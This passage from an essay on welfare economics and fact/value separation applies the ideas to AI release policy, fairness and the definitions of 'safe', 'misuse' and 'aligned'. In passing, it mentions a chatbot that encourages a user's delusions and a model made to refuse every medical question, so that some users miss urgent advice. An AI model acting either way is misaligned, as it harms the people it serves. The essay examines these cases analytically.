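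Scitovsky proposed calling a change an improvement only if it passes the test and its reversal fails. This removes the contradiction but leaves cases like Adam and Eve's undecided. The verdict also still depends on distribution. If Eve actually gives Adam the cotton, the project becomes a Pareto improvement, although the total amounts of wheat and cotton are the same as when she keeps it. Paul Samuelson concluded in 1950 that an analyst would have to compare every distribution possible under one policy with every distribution possible under the other. Few real policies would do better in every comparison.

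Just and colleagues argue that the flaw hardly matters in practice. Adam and Eve start and finish in wasteful situations. If an acre of land can grow either crop, Adam could have grown one unit of each from the start, and once people have made such obvious improvements, the reversal disappears. If production possibilities are fixed, a reversal also requires an inferior good, which people want less of as they get richer. If they are not fixed, it requires two policies that each allow some combinations of goods that the other does not. They think this is rare, because new technology usually adds to what an economy can produce and governments can adjust most policies by degrees.

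This defence may suit AI policy less well than it suits dams or roads. Withholding a model could give a society more security and fewer services, and releasing it could do the opposite. A company can widen access gradually while a model stays on the company's servers, but it can't partly undo a public download.

The dollar totals that analysts use have another problem. Robin Boadway showed in 1974 that when prices change, the sum of what winners would pay, minus what losers would need in compensation, can be positive both for a change and for its reversal. Feldman calls this "the rule, not the exception" for moves between efficient situations. It doesn't arise if relative prices stay the same, and he writes that applied economists have to hope that price changes are not too large. That hope seems reasonable for a decision to delay one model by a few weeks, but it would be unreasonable for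 a decision that led to the automation of most office work, because that would change wages and prices throughout the economy.

### Does "efficient" already mean "better"?

In *A Critique of Welfare Economics*, Little made an objection that would apply even to a test with no logical flaws. Calling a change efficient in a policy debate, or saying that it increases welfare, already recommends it. An economist may define "efficient" as "passes the compensation test", but a minister who hears that immediate release is efficient will take this as a reason to release the model. Little therefore wanted economists to ask openly whether a change also distributes income well. The health economist Uwe Reinhardt, quoted in *Equity and the Pareto Principle*, advised readers that "a red warning light should go on in your mind" when economists call something efficient.

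Mark Blaug extended the objection to the Pareto criterion, arguing that it rests on three value judgements: that each person is the best judge of her own welfare, that only the welfare of individuals counts towards social welfare, and that one person's welfare can't be compared with another's. Hands accepts the first two as value judgements if "optimal" is supposed to mean "desirable", but thinks the third concerns the limits of scientific method. AI gives the first two some practical importance. Someone who depends on a chatbot that encourages her delusions may pay a great deal to keep it, even if it harms her. A person who thinks that AI systems could have interests of their own, or that democratic institutions matter apart from anyone's welfare, rejects the idea that only human welfare counts.

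Chris Archibald and Pieter Hennipman defended efficiency as a purely factual concept. Archibald held that economists take people's wants as given and study how different arrangements change what people can choose. In his view, calling the result an index of welfare is not a recommendation. Hennipman said that an efficiency finding supports a policy only for someone who already wants efficiency, and that nobody is obliged to want it. He gave the example that one may well prefer an inefficient Gestapo to an efficient one.

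This defence works, but it doesn't let economists say which policy is better. If "efficient" means only that the winners could compensate the losers, an analyst can report it as neutrally as she reports a number of deaths. But she is then in Robbins's position, describing one consequence of a policy and leaving the choice to somebody else. Hicks wanted economists to be able to tell a government that one policy was better than another, and for that they have to add that efficiency is worth having. Bromley (1990) draws a similar conclusion in *The Ideology of Efficiency*. He thinks that an economist can analyse policy objectively, but that efficiency has no special claim to be the objective standard.

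### Sen's liberal paradox

The Pareto principle holds that if everybody prefers one option to another, the preferred option is better for society. Even this principle, which looks like the safest part of the approach, can conflict with a very small amount of personal liberty, as Sen (1970) showed in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*.

Sen's example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Prude can read it, Lewd can read it, or nobody can. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, because he thinks it would do Prude good, and would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

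1. Whether Prude reads the book or nobody does is Prude's business. He prefers nobody, so "nobody reads it" is better than "Prude reads it".
2. Whether Lewd reads the book or nobody does is Lewd's business. He wants to read it, so "Lewd reads it" is better than "nobody reads it".
3. Both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so by the Pareto principle it is better.

The three rankings form a circle, so whichever option society chooses, another is ranked above it. Sen proved that the same problem can arise beyond the example of the book. No rule for ranking outcomes can work for every possible set of preferences, obey the Pareto principle, and give at least two people the final say over at least one pair of options each.

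Claude Hillinger and Victoria Lapham objected that Sen had misdescribed liberalism. They argued that there is no general presumption in favour of free choice when one person's choice affects the welfare of others, and that Lewd's reading affects Prude's welfare because Prude minds it. Sen replied in 1971 that this account was an "empty box" that protects a person's freedom only as long as nobody objects to what she does. He said it would not support privacy or minority rights, the things liberals usually have to defend.

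Others have suggested a deal in which Prude reads the book and Lewd agrees not to. Both would prefer that to Lewd reading it, and a liberal can let people trade away their rights. Sen answered that somebody would have to check that Prude was really reading, which would be illiberal. A more promising reply uses the Pareto principle only to choose a general system of rights, then lets people do as they like within it. This avoids the circle, but only by denying that unanimous preference always settles which outcome is better.

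The remaining defence is to ignore preferences about other people's private lives. Cost-benefit analysts also have to choose whether to count such preferences. Suppose a woman would pay $500 to keep an AI companion, and 1,000 neighbours who will never meet it would each pay $1 to have it banned, only because they disapprove. The ban passes the cost-benefit test if the analyst counts the neighbours' $1,000. It fails if the analyst leaves that money out because the companion is none of their business, but then the analyst has taken a side on what people are entitled to object to.

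## The view that values should be stated first and then used in the calculation

An analyst who cannot avoid value judgements can state them before she starts to calculate. Abram Bergson showed how in *A Reformulation of Certain Aspects of Welfare Economics* (Burk 1938), which he signed with his original surname, and Paul Samuelson developed the idea in 1947. Samuelson agreed with Robbins that nobody can infer ethical conclusions the way scientists infer hypotheses. But he argued that economists can still take various value judgements as premises and work out the consequences, in a passage that Atkinson quotes with approval in *Economics as a Moral Science*.

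The analyst doesn't have to share these premises, just as a lawyer can work out what follows from a statute she opposes. The analyst's conclusion has the form "if a poorer person's dollar counts for this much more than a richer person's, testing is better than release".

Robbins also allowed conditional advice, so his position is close to Bergson and Samuelson's. They differ mostly over who should make the condition precise. Robbins took people's ends as given, while Bergson and Samuelson thought economists should write down possible ends precisely enough to calculate with. Their approach helps when ministers have asked only for a "safe release", because the analyst can show them several precise versions of what they might mean and ask which comes closest.

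### Three kinds of social welfare function

The premise takes the form of a social welfare function. If U₁ is the first person's wellbeing, U₂ the second person's, and so on for n people, the general form is

W = F(U₁, U₂, …, Uₙ)

where F is a rule that turns the n numbers into a single score, W, for the whole society. Bergson and Samuelson usually assumed the Pareto principle but otherwise left F open, and Samuelson wrote that "any possible opinion is admissible". Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005), in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, point out that this made the function useless for policy decisions, because nobody can calculate with a rule that has no definite shape.

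Utilitarians give it one by adding up everyone's wellbeing. People who want to give priority to the worse off first transform each person's wellbeing, for example by taking its square root, so that the same gain counts for more when it goes to someone who has less. A worst-off-first function looks only at the lowest level of wellbeing. The three can disagree even about two people:

| Outcome | Ann's wellbeing | Ben's wellbeing | Sum | Sum of square roots | Lowest |
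|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 100 | **109** | 13 | 9 |
| B | 36 | 64 | 100 | **14** | 36 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 80 | 12.6 | **40** |

The utilitarian chooses A, although Ann does very badly there. Utilitarians can still favour giving money to the poor, using the argument for redistribution that Robbins criticised. The worst-off-first function ranks C highest, although Ben is 60 worse off there than in A. Economists often attribute this function to the philosopher John Rawls, but Atkinson admits that he and his colleagues grossly simplified Rawls's view. Rawls put basic liberties first and compared people by resources such as income and rights.

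All three functions require the comparisons of wellbeing that Robbins thought science could not make. Bergson proposed making them openly, as ethical premises. Fleurbaey and Mongin show that another kind of function does not need to compare satisfactions. Suppose several people share a stock of money and computing time. For each person, the analyst finds the fraction of the whole stock that that person would consider exactly as good as her actual share. Society's score is the lowest of these fractions. If Ann's fraction is 30% and Ben's is 45%, the score is 30%. A change that moves Ann to 35% and Ben to 40% is an improvement because it raises the score to 35%.

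To calculate this, the analyst needs to know only each person's preferences. No one person's preferences decide the result, although some critics had inferred from a variant of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem that one person's would have to. But the analyst still compares people, by what they have instead of what they feel, and choosing to look at the lowest fraction is a value judgement.

### The three-policy example with weights

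When every dollar counted equally, the move from a year of testing to immediate release passed by $400. To weight dollars by income instead, the analyst can multiply each person's gain or loss by their income raised to the power of minus γ (gamma), where γ measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as a person gets richer. At γ = 0 that value doesn't fall, and γ = 1 corresponds to logarithmic utility.

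An early user earns five times as much as an exposed person, and a worker earns twice as much. If a dollar to the exposed person counts as 1, the weighted total is therefore

$900 × 5^(−γ) + $100 × 2^(−γ) − $600

| γ | Early user | Worker | Exposed person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +$900 | +$100 | −$600 | +$400 |
| 0.34 | +$521 | +$79 | −$600 | $0 |
| 1 | +$180 | +$50 | −$600 | −$370 |
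| 2 | +$36 | +$25 | −$600 | −$539 |

The move breaks even at a γ of about 0.34, where a dollar to the exposed person counts 1.7 times as much as a dollar to the early user. Above that value, testing is better. As γ rises, the gains to the other two groups shrink towards zero and the exposed person's loss determines the result, as it would under a worst-off-first function.

Stating values first makes it possible to locate a disagreement. Suppose a minister uses γ = 0 and a critic uses γ = 1. The minister will favour release if the exposed person loses less than $1,000, and the critic only if the loss is less than $230. If the estimated loss is $600, they disagree, and more research on fraud won't help unless it moves the estimate below $230 or above $1,000. But if better fraud protection cut the loss to $200, both would favour release without either changing their values.

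Two people can also choose the same γ for different reasons. One may think that an extra dollar does five times as much for the wellbeing of someone on $20,000 as for someone on $100,000. Another may think that it does only twice as much, but that gains to people who are worse off matter more. The first might lower her γ a long way in response to evidence about income and happiness, while the second would still have a moral reason for a high one. To find out what people disagree about, an analyst has to ask for their reasons as well as their choice of γ.

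### Winners and losers from AI systems

The economist Maximilian Kasy applies this framework to AI. In *No Data in the Void* (2019), he argues that evidence can't lead to a policy decision until somebody has settled who counts, how to measure each person's welfare, and how much weight each person gets. Leaving the decision to the market also settles the weights, because people then count in proportion to their disposable income.

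In *The Political Economy of AI*, Kasy (2024) defines an AI system as one that maximises a single measurable objective. People have many conflicting objectives, so almost every system creates winners and losers. AI researchers usually describe the alignment problem as a gap between what a machine pursues and what humans want. Kasy thinks the gap is often between the people who choose the machine's objective and everyone else. For example, a social network's algorithm may harm teenagers' mental health by maximising advertising clicks, but it is doing exactly what the company wants, so better engineering would not resolve the conflict.

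The framework also changes what counts as a fair hiring algorithm. Many definitions of fairness require an algorithm to treat people of equal merit alike, where merit means something like the profit a worker would bring to the firm. Suppose applicants are either productive or unproductive, and the algorithm can tell them apart perfectly. A firm that hires all the productive applicants and nobody else then passes several standard tests of fairness, even if nearly all the jobs go to one group. A social welfare function requires the analyst to consider the effects on everyone, including the people the firm rejects. A programme that compensates for earlier disadvantages can therefore raise social welfare even if it fails the fairness tests. Better surveillance can help an algorithm pass those tests but lower social welfare, by making predictions more accurate and people's treatment more unequal.

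Kasy also suggests running the calculation backwards, from the policies a society has to the weights that would justify them. If the government in the example chose immediate release, and its weights depended on income in the way described above, its γ would have to be below 0.34. He thinks such weights can show whose interests have power. They can also mislead, because a government that underestimated the harm from fraud would look as if it didn't care about the victims.

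Kasy does not present his own conclusions as neutral. He thinks economists should consistently side with people who are worse off, and he wants democratic control over the objectives of AI systems and over the data and computing power behind them. The framework alone supports neither conclusion. Someone could set γ = 0 in the same formula, or accept Kasy's weights and still think that an expert regulator would help the worse off more than democratic control would.

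### Can anyone observe the right parameters?

If economists could measure γ, the analyst wouldn't have to choose it. People's attitudes to risk provide some evidence of its value. Someone who is indifferent between keeping her current income and a coin toss that would either double or halve it is behaving as if her own γ were 1. But her choice is only about her own income, so using it to weigh her losses against other people's gains is a further step. John Harsanyi gave an argument for that step, though it needs ethical premises of its own.

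The best-known attempt to settle such parameters with market data comes from climate policy. In 2006 Nicholas Stern's review for the British government called for strong and immediate cuts in emissions. The American economist William Nordhaus favoured a slower start. Much of their disagreement was about the discount rate, the yearly rate at which future benefits count for less than present ones. Both used a formula that goes back to Frank Ramsey:

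r = ρ + γg

Here r is the discount rate for goods and services, g is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and ρ (rho) is the rate at which the evaluator discounts future wellbeing itself, however rich people will be. The term γg reflects the idea that an extra dollar will do less for people in the future if they are richer than we are.

| | ρ | γ | g | r | Value today of avoiding $1 million of damage in 100 years |
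|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | about $249,000 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | about $4,700 |

On Stern's numbers, it is worth spending more than 50 times as much today to prevent the same damage. He thought a person's wellbeing should not count for less because they are born later, and set ρ slightly above zero only to allow for the chance that humanity will not survive. Atkinson notes that Ramsey himself called discounting future wellbeing "ethically indefensible", while Robert Lucas, a leading macroeconomist, discounted it at 5% a year in 1987. At that rate, wellbeing loses half its weight in about 14 years.

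Nordhaus objected that Stern's numbers didn't fit the returns people earn on investments, and chose his own ρ and γ so that r would match them. If investments earn 5.5% a year, $249,000 grows to about $53 million in a century, so spending it to prevent $1 million of damage would be a poor way to help our descendants. Even someone who shares all of Stern's values has to take that into account. But like the compensation test, the argument relies on a payment that may never happen. It works only if somebody makes the investment, several generations leave it alone, and money can make up for the damage.

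Market data also can't identify both parameters, because there is one equation and two unknowns. If r is 5.5% and g is 2%, Nordhaus's ρ of 1.5% and γ of 2 fit the data, but so do a ρ of 0.1% and a γ of 2.7. Someone who agrees with Stern that future wellbeing counts almost as much as present wellbeing can therefore match Nordhaus's market rate. There is also no single market rate to match, since shares have paid much more than safe government bonds over long periods.

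More data could narrow some of these gaps but not settle how much the interests of people born in 2100 should count, because those people take no part in today's markets. Today's savers decide mostly for themselves and their families. Their behaviour is evidence of how much they care about later generations, which may be more or less than they should.

A high γ also has opposite effects in the two calculations. It protects the poorest group in the three-policy example, but in the discounting formula it reduces what people today should give up for the future, because people today are the poor ones in that formula. If AI raised growth to 10% a year, as in the gamble Wolfers considered, even Stern's ρ and γ would give a discount rate of 10.1%. If consumption instead fell by 1% a year, the rate would be −0.9%, so a dollar lost in the future would count for more than a dollar lost today.

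### What a formula can hide

A report that states γ at the top can still contain other value judgements, which readers may miss. Mongin describes Bergson and Samuelson as believing that economists' value judgements are few, easy to discover and separable from the rest of their work, and he denies all three claims. In the three-policy example, somebody also decided to leave out people abroad and to measure the harm of fraud by the money that would compensate for it, and changing γ would not correct either decision.

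Atkinson found a hidden judgement in the Human Development Index, which the United Nations uses to compare countries by life expectancy, education and income. The index used the logarithm of income because extra income matters less to people who already have a lot. But it took the logarithm of a country's average income, so who received the money made no difference. If AI doubled the early users' incomes to $200,000 and left the other two groups where they were, average income would rise by 62.5%, and the index would rise as much as if everyone's income had grown by 62.5%. If the index instead averaged the logarithms of each person's income, the change would be equivalent to a 26% rise for everyone. Atkinson's figures show a large difference in practice, with American household income growing about half a percentage point a year more slowly between 1967 and 2006 when measured in the second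 way.

Defenders of explicit functions can reply that Atkinson found the problem because the United Nations had published its formula. If it had only announced that living standards were improving, he would have had much less to check. People who judge policies without a formula also have to decide who counts and how to measure harm, and they may do so without noticing. This is a good reply when readers have the time and training to examine the calculation, but a minister who reads only the summary may trust the result more because it came from a formula.

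### Who chooses the function?

Samuelson expected the values to come from society, but societies rarely state them precisely, so economists have to guess. Manski (2025) warns in *What is the general Welfare?* that economists may choose functions that justify policies they already favour and present advocacy as science. In the three-policy example, an analyst who wanted immediate release could report results for γ at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, all of which would support it, while one who wanted testing could report results for 0.5, 1 and 2.

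Reporting the break-even value of 0.34 makes this trick harder. The analyst can also look for conclusions that hold under many functions, or report each group's gains and losses and let readers supply the weights. *Optimal Policy Choices Under Uncertainty* (Moon, 2026) formalizes this last approach for governments that fund many policies at once. The researcher estimates each policy's benefits and net costs, and the weights on the people affected enter the calculation separately.

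Even the researcher's part of that work requires care. When Moon applied the method to 127 policies, choices based on the raw estimates reduced estimated welfare, because statistical noise alone made some policies look good. Correcting the estimates for this noise led to choices that increased estimated welfare.

These methods limit the analyst's influence without removing it. The figure of 0.34 doesn't help someone who thinks weights should depend on who agreed to bear the risk, because γ adjusts only for income. If the analyst reports one total for "the public", no reader can give the exposed people extra weight. She has to decide which differences between people might matter to her readers. She can do that without endorsing anyone's view, for example by asking each group what it wants the table to show, but she can still leave out something important.

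### Rights and fair procedure

Suppose a company could build a better medical model by using patients' records without their consent, and the weighted gains exceed the losses at every value of γ. Someone who thinks patients have a right to refuse will reject the plan without disputing the numbers. Kasy accepts that his framework excludes some views of this kind, such as the libertarian view that an outcome is just if it results from private property, contracts and voluntary exchange, whatever its effect on welfare.

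The economist Clifford Hildreth suggested in 1953 that analysts could remove ethically unacceptable options first and then rank the rest. This works well for a clear prohibition, such as a ban on using the records without consent, but less well for policies that only make a violation more likely. Almost any medical model carries some risk of leaking private data, so a rule against any such risk would exclude nearly every option, and someone would have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

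Manski would let the function reflect people's preferences about fairness and how others are treated, as well as about their own lives. But the patients' protection would then depend on how many people cared about it and how strongly. Most defenders of a right to refuse want it to hold even when it is unpopular.

Bergson's original function is more flexible than either proposal because, as Atkinson notes, it could depend on things other than individual utilities. An analyst could subtract a fixed amount from W for every patient whose records the company used without consent. To set that amount, she would need to know how large a gain in wellbeing would justify one violation, and many people who believe in rights would say that no gain is large enough.

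## The view that facts and values cannot be fully separated

An analyst who has stated her values still has to describe the policies she is comparing. If she writes that a year of testing would make a model "safe" or prevent "misuse", her description may already favour one side. Some economists and philosophers think disclosing her values can't fully solve this problem, because many of the words people need to describe social life are both descriptive and evaluative.

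### Myrdal on questions and concepts

The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal led a large study of racial inequality in the United States. In its report, *An American Dilemma*, Myrdal (1944) denied that scientific facts exist by themselves for scientists to discover. An investigator has to choose a problem, define terms, classify data and decide where to stop tracing causes, and she could have made each of these choices differently.

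Even measuring real wages requires such choices. Myrdal pointed out that an economist must decide whether to use hourly or annual pay, and which goods to count as necessities. If hourly pay rises by 10% while employers cut hours by 20%, annual pay falls by 12%. An economist who compares the wages of Black and white workers can also choose to compare everyone, or only people with similar jobs and schooling. If discrimination kept Black workers out of good jobs and schools, the narrower comparison leaves out part of the effect of discrimination.

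These examples support the weak claim that values guide what people study and how they measure it. Few defenders of neutrality would deny this. Weber, for example, held that a social scientist's choice of question involves values but the answer should not. Both wage figures in the example are correct, whatever the economist thinks of employers. Similarly, Lifland measured Anthropic's delay in days of postponement because postponement matters to Lifland, but this doesn't make the estimate less factual.

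A much stronger claim is that no factual statement is free of values. Myrdal came close to it in 1958, when he wrote that the concepts of social science "cannot be defined except in terms of political valuations" (quoted in Mongin). Mongin replies that an economist can study French income inequality without feeling that it is good or bad. She presumably finds the subject interesting, but that is no reason to think her figures are biased. Tons of cement, numbers of supermarkets and income tax rates are not evaluative concepts. Mongin's reply seems decisive against the strong claim, and Myrdal himself had accepted in 1944 that scientists can record and analyse facts objectively.

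Myrdal advised social scientists to state their values more thoroughly and to define their terms in relation to explicit value premises. He distrusted two common alternatives. Some authors replaced loaded words such as "discrimination" with new technical ones, but Myrdal expected the new words to become just as loaded once people used them for the same things. Others reported the facts and left the conclusions to politicians, as Robbins would have allowed. Myrdal objected that the facts are too complicated to understand until somebody organises them for a practical purpose, and that organising them requires value premises.

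### Putnam on thick concepts

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays* (2004) that a single word can both describe and evaluate. His main example was "cruel". A historian can use the word to describe a king, but a parent who calls a teacher very cruel is criticising him, and would puzzle us by adding, without explanation, that he is a very good teacher. Philosophers call such terms thick concepts, in contrast to thin ones such as "good" and "wrong", which evaluate something without describing it in much detail.

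R. M. Hare, who thought that value judgements work like commands, resisted this in two ways. For some words, he denied that the evaluation was part of the meaning. He cited a schoolboy who hit a classmate for spitting in his face, then cheerfully agreed with the teacher that hitting him was rude. Hare concluded that someone can call an act rude without condemning it. Putnam answers that the boy may have thought rudeness was bad but that his classmate deserved it. It can be informative to say that rudeness is sometimes right, but not that going to a restaurant is sometimes right, which suggests that calling something rude already implies a criticism.

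Hare's other reply was that a thick term splits into a neutral description and an attitude. "Cruel" might mean "causes deep suffering", plus disapproval. An analyst could then keep the description and drop the disapproval. Putnam objected that this description doesn't match the acts we call cruel. Surgeons caused terrible pain before anaesthesia, but they were not usually being cruel. Someone who deliberately leads a talented young person into dissipation, so that the talent is wasted, may be very cruel without causing obvious pain.

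Hare could look for a better description, but John McDowell argued that there may be none to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* sets out his argument roughly as follows:

1. If "cruel" splits into a neutral description and an attitude, someone could use the description to pick out all the cruel acts without understanding why people condemn them.
2. Nobody could do this, because new cases resemble the old ones only from the point of view of people who care about cruelty.
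3. So "cruel" does not split in this way.

Stephan Burton rejects the first step. On his analysis, "selfish" means something like "bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first". The description and the evaluation are separate parts of the meaning, but the description also covers acts that aren't selfish. This is a good defence of separability, but it does little to help an analyst avoid evaluation, because she still has to judge which instances of putting oneself first are bad.

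The second step is also open to doubt. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that large language models can often use evaluative adjectives in appropriate contexts. They may have learned the relevant point of view, or only how to predict what people who hold it would say. Either way, they learned from human writing that was already full of evaluations, so their success doesn't show that a neutral description exists.

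However, a speaker can apply a thick term without endorsing its values. Putnam asks only that the speaker be able to imagine holding them. An atheist who knows a religion well can tell which jokes its followers would call blasphemous. Similarly, an analyst could report what a regulator would call safe, which is the kind of study Weber recommended. But when the regulator has never considered a similar case, as will often happen with a new technology, the analyst has to extend the regulator's standard herself.

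### Sen against Robbins

Putnam used the work of Amartya Sen to show what economics loses by avoiding thick concepts. Robbins had written that economics and ethics could be associated only by "mere juxtaposition", since economics deals with ascertainable facts and ethics with valuations and obligations. Sen assesses how well people are doing by their capabilities, meaning their real freedom to do and be things they have reason to value, such as being well nourished, avoiding premature death, having self-respect and taking part in the life of the community. Putnam argues that almost none of these phrases can be split into a factual part and an evaluative part, and that economists can't describe deprivation properly without them.

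Income alone is a very incomplete measure of well-being. Sen found that men in China and in the Indian state of Kerala were more likely to reach old age than African American men, who had much higher incomes. Measuring whether people's desires are satisfied can also mislead, because people who have been deprived for a long time often learn to want less.

But the survival figures are ordinary facts. A demographer can count how many men reach 75 without deciding which deaths are premature. Robbins could accept the count and ask somebody else to decide whether it shows deprivation. Putnam's argument is more convincing against an economist who wants to say who is badly off without making a value judgement.

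Putnam thought that people can reason about values, not that facts are subjective. He thought that "that's a value judgement" too often serves as an excuse to stop reasoning. Two people who disagree about whether a life without schooling is a deprived one can each give reasons and learn from the other's, although Robbins had written that a disagreement about ends leaves no room for argument.

### Mongin's intermediate position

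Mongin distinguishes four theses about value judgements in economists' professional work:

| Thesis | Defended by | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Strong neutrality | Robbins | Economists should not make any |
| Weak neutrality | Bergson, Samuelson, Little | Economists may make some, but these are few, easy to spot and separable from factual claims |
| Weak non-neutrality | Mongin | Economists may make many, some of them hard to spot or inseparable from factual claims, but many statements remain factual |
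| Strong non-neutrality | Myrdal | Value judgements run through all of economics |

Mongin uses an example from macroeconomics to show that these value judgements are numerous. Milton Friedman recommended that central banks increase the money supply by a fixed percentage each year. He argued that faster growth would raise employment only for a while and leave lasting inflation behind. Preferring the fixed rule therefore meant weighing a temporary rise in employment against lasting inflation. Friedman's critics had many objections, but according to Mongin, nobody objected that economists should not judge the objectives of policy.

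Some value judgements are hard to spot because economists make them while reconstructing other people's values. Weber thought a social scientist could set out the syndicalist's convictions as a consistent whole without sharing any of them. But Mongin points out that real people's values are often inconsistent or incomplete. Suppose ministers want a model released this year and also want no risk of a serious accident. The analyst can use logic to show that they can't have both, but not to decide which aim to drop from her account of what they "really" want. She may keep the one she agrees with, possibly without her or her readers noticing.

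Mongin illustrates the inseparability of facts and values with a disagreement about poverty. One economist says that people who are well fed and have basic schooling and health care are not poor. Another replies that such people are poor if they can afford nothing more. The two economists may agree about every family's income, diet and schooling, so more data won't settle the matter. They have to discuss how bad it is to live with only the necessities. Separating a factual sense of "poverty" from an evaluative one would not help, because each economist uses the word to describe and evaluate at once.

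Mongin disagrees with Robbins, holding that economists make value judgements in their work and are often justified in doing so. He also thinks Robbins relied too heavily on Hume's law, which could at most keep recommendations out of economics, but not evaluations such as "these people are poor". He disagrees with Myrdal about how much of economics mixes fact and value. Mongin thinks only some economic statements combine the two inseparably. In his view, a tax rate is still a plain fact, and so is a report that voters consider the tax unfair. He places statements that fit neither category, or both, in a buffer area between the clearly factual and the clearly normative.

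This thesis seems the most plausible of the four, but it makes an analyst's work harder because she has to examine her words one by one. Mongin has no precise test for finding the evaluative words, but he offers some rough signs. One is that people may keep disagreeing about whether an evaluative word applies when evidence would have settled a factual dispute.

### Safe, harm, misuse and aligned

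By that test, much of the vocabulary of AI policy is thick. Even Lifland's estimate of Anthropic's delay depends on which capabilities count as dangerous. A forecaster can avoid the word "dangerous" by naming a milestone, such as full automation of AI research, but other words are harder to replace.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, adopts the standard engineering definition of safety as preventing a system from affecting its surroundings "in an undesirable or harmful way". Recent definitions of safety for AI also use evaluative words. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) refers to "unintended harmful outcomes", and *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (2025) refers to "undesirable behavior".

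Engineers can still turn the definition into something measurable. In an example from Khlaaf, a self-driving car must not cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. Anyone with the right instruments can check that. But somebody chose 2 rather than 1 or 3, and decided that the rule need not protect speeding drivers. The measure also leaves out part of what people mean by safety, since a car could obey the rule and still terrify a cyclist who keeps riding steadily. Someone must also judge how much testing is enough to conclude that the car complies, which is a matter of inductive risk. If a regulator certified such cars as "Grade 2" to avoid calling them safe, buyers would soon take the label to mean safe, as Myrdal would have predicted.

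The definition of "AI safety" also determines what government spending on it is for. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) compare three conceptions of the field. One focuses on catastrophes from future systems, which makes research on bias and privacy marginal. Another treats the field as a branch of safety engineering, which excludes much philosophical and governance work. They prefer the third, which includes all research that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI. They argue that it explains what the field's existing projects have in common, and that it would help to reduce harm because a field's boundaries affect which research gets priority and which experts governments consult. Their choice of definition therefore rests partly on the practical goal of reducing harm, which they state openly.

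The value judgement in that definition is in the word "harm". Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that safety research assumes the outcomes it tries to prevent are harmful, and that work questioning this assumption often falls outside the field. Counts of deaths or stolen dollars capture some harms fairly well. Over-reliance on AI, which also appears on researchers' lists of harms, is harder to capture this way. Hours of use per day are easy to record, but a disabled person who uses a model for six hours a day may be more independent as a result. Lost income is also measurable, but a worker wronged by a company can lose the same amount as a shopkeeper whose customers have found a better shop.

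A neutral measure can also improve while the thing it is meant to track gets worse. Baujard (2022) warns in *Ethics and technique in welfare economics* that a policy may raise the quantity economists use to measure wellbeing while lowering wellbeing itself. Similarly, an AI company could reduce its count of dangerous medical answers to zero by making its model refuse every medical question, but some users would then miss urgent advice.

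"Misuse" means using something wrongly, so a neutral replacement has to rely on a rule that somebody else has made. An analyst could count uses that break the law or the company's terms of service. But a dissident who uses a model to get around censorship may be breaking the law, and a company's terms may permit surveillance that many people think is wrong. Replacing the word works better when the act is specific. In the three-policy example, "people exposed to misuse" could become "people whom criminals might trick out of money", and hardly anyone would object. However, the original label presented that group's losses as a wrong, while the label "workers" didn't even mention that the workers expected to lose their jobs.

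"Aligned" is the easiest of the four to replace, as long as the analyst says whom the system is aligned with. "The model followed its operator's instructions in 97% of tests" is a factual claim, and it would not be praise if the operator were a fraudster. Khlaaf objects to treating alignment as a kind of safety because a system can do what its makers intend and still harm other people. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that a system perfectly aligned with the intentions of the organisation that runs it can lead to bad outcomes if that organisation's goals conflict with other people's.

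Anthropic, however, delayed its model partly to improve alignment with human values, which tests of obedience don't measure. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) reports that researchers often treat alignment as a formal property to verify, and use benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) in place of normative criteria. But a high score only shows that the model did well on the benchmark. To conclude that the model fits human values, someone has to decide whose values the benchmark should represent, and the early users and the workers in the three-policy example would probably disagree about that.

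## Can a recommendation be derived from facts alone?

Many statements about AI are plainly factual, even if words like "safe" and "aligned" mix fact and value. An analyst might hope to derive a recommendation from these factual statements without adding any values of her own. Robbins relied on Hume's law to deny that this is possible, but philosophers have challenged the law, and its simplest version is false.

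Take a short argument for slowing down: a year's delay would lower the chance of a catastrophe by two percentage points, so we should delay. It sounds reasonable because almost everyone wants to avoid catastrophes. But someone could accept the two points and still favour release, because she thinks the delay would cost too much. With some invented numbers, the full argument might look like this:

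1. A year's delay would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills a billion people by two percentage points.
2. It would also hold up new medical treatments, and five million people would die as a result.
3. The only alternative is immediate release, and the two policies don't differ in any other way.
4. It is better to lower the risk by two points than to prevent those five million deaths.
5. We should choose the better policy.
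6. So we should delay.

Premises 1 to 3 are positive claims, while 4 and 5 are normative. Premise 4 is needed because arithmetic shows only that fewer people would die on average with a delay. An extra 2% chance of a billion deaths amounts to 20 million expected deaths, four times the five million that the delay would cause. To conclude that delay is better, the analyst also has to count that 2% chance as worse than five million certain deaths. Someone who thinks a government has no right to stop the company could reject premise 5. People leave out a premise that everybody accepts, such as that it is bad when people die, because it is obvious, but the argument doesn't work without it.

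### What Hume wrote

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (book 3, part 1, section 1), the Scottish philosopher David Hume complained about how other authors wrote about morality. They began with ordinary claims about God or human affairs, joined by "is" and "is not", and then suddenly every sentence contained an "ought" or an "ought not". He thought this change was easy to miss but extremely important. He said they should explain how they could deduce an "ought" from claims of an entirely different kind, since this seemed to him "altogether inconceivable".

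Just before this passage, he asked readers to examine a wilful murder and look for the fact that they call vice. He said they would find passions, motives and thoughts, but would not find the vice until they looked into themselves and found a feeling of disapproval.

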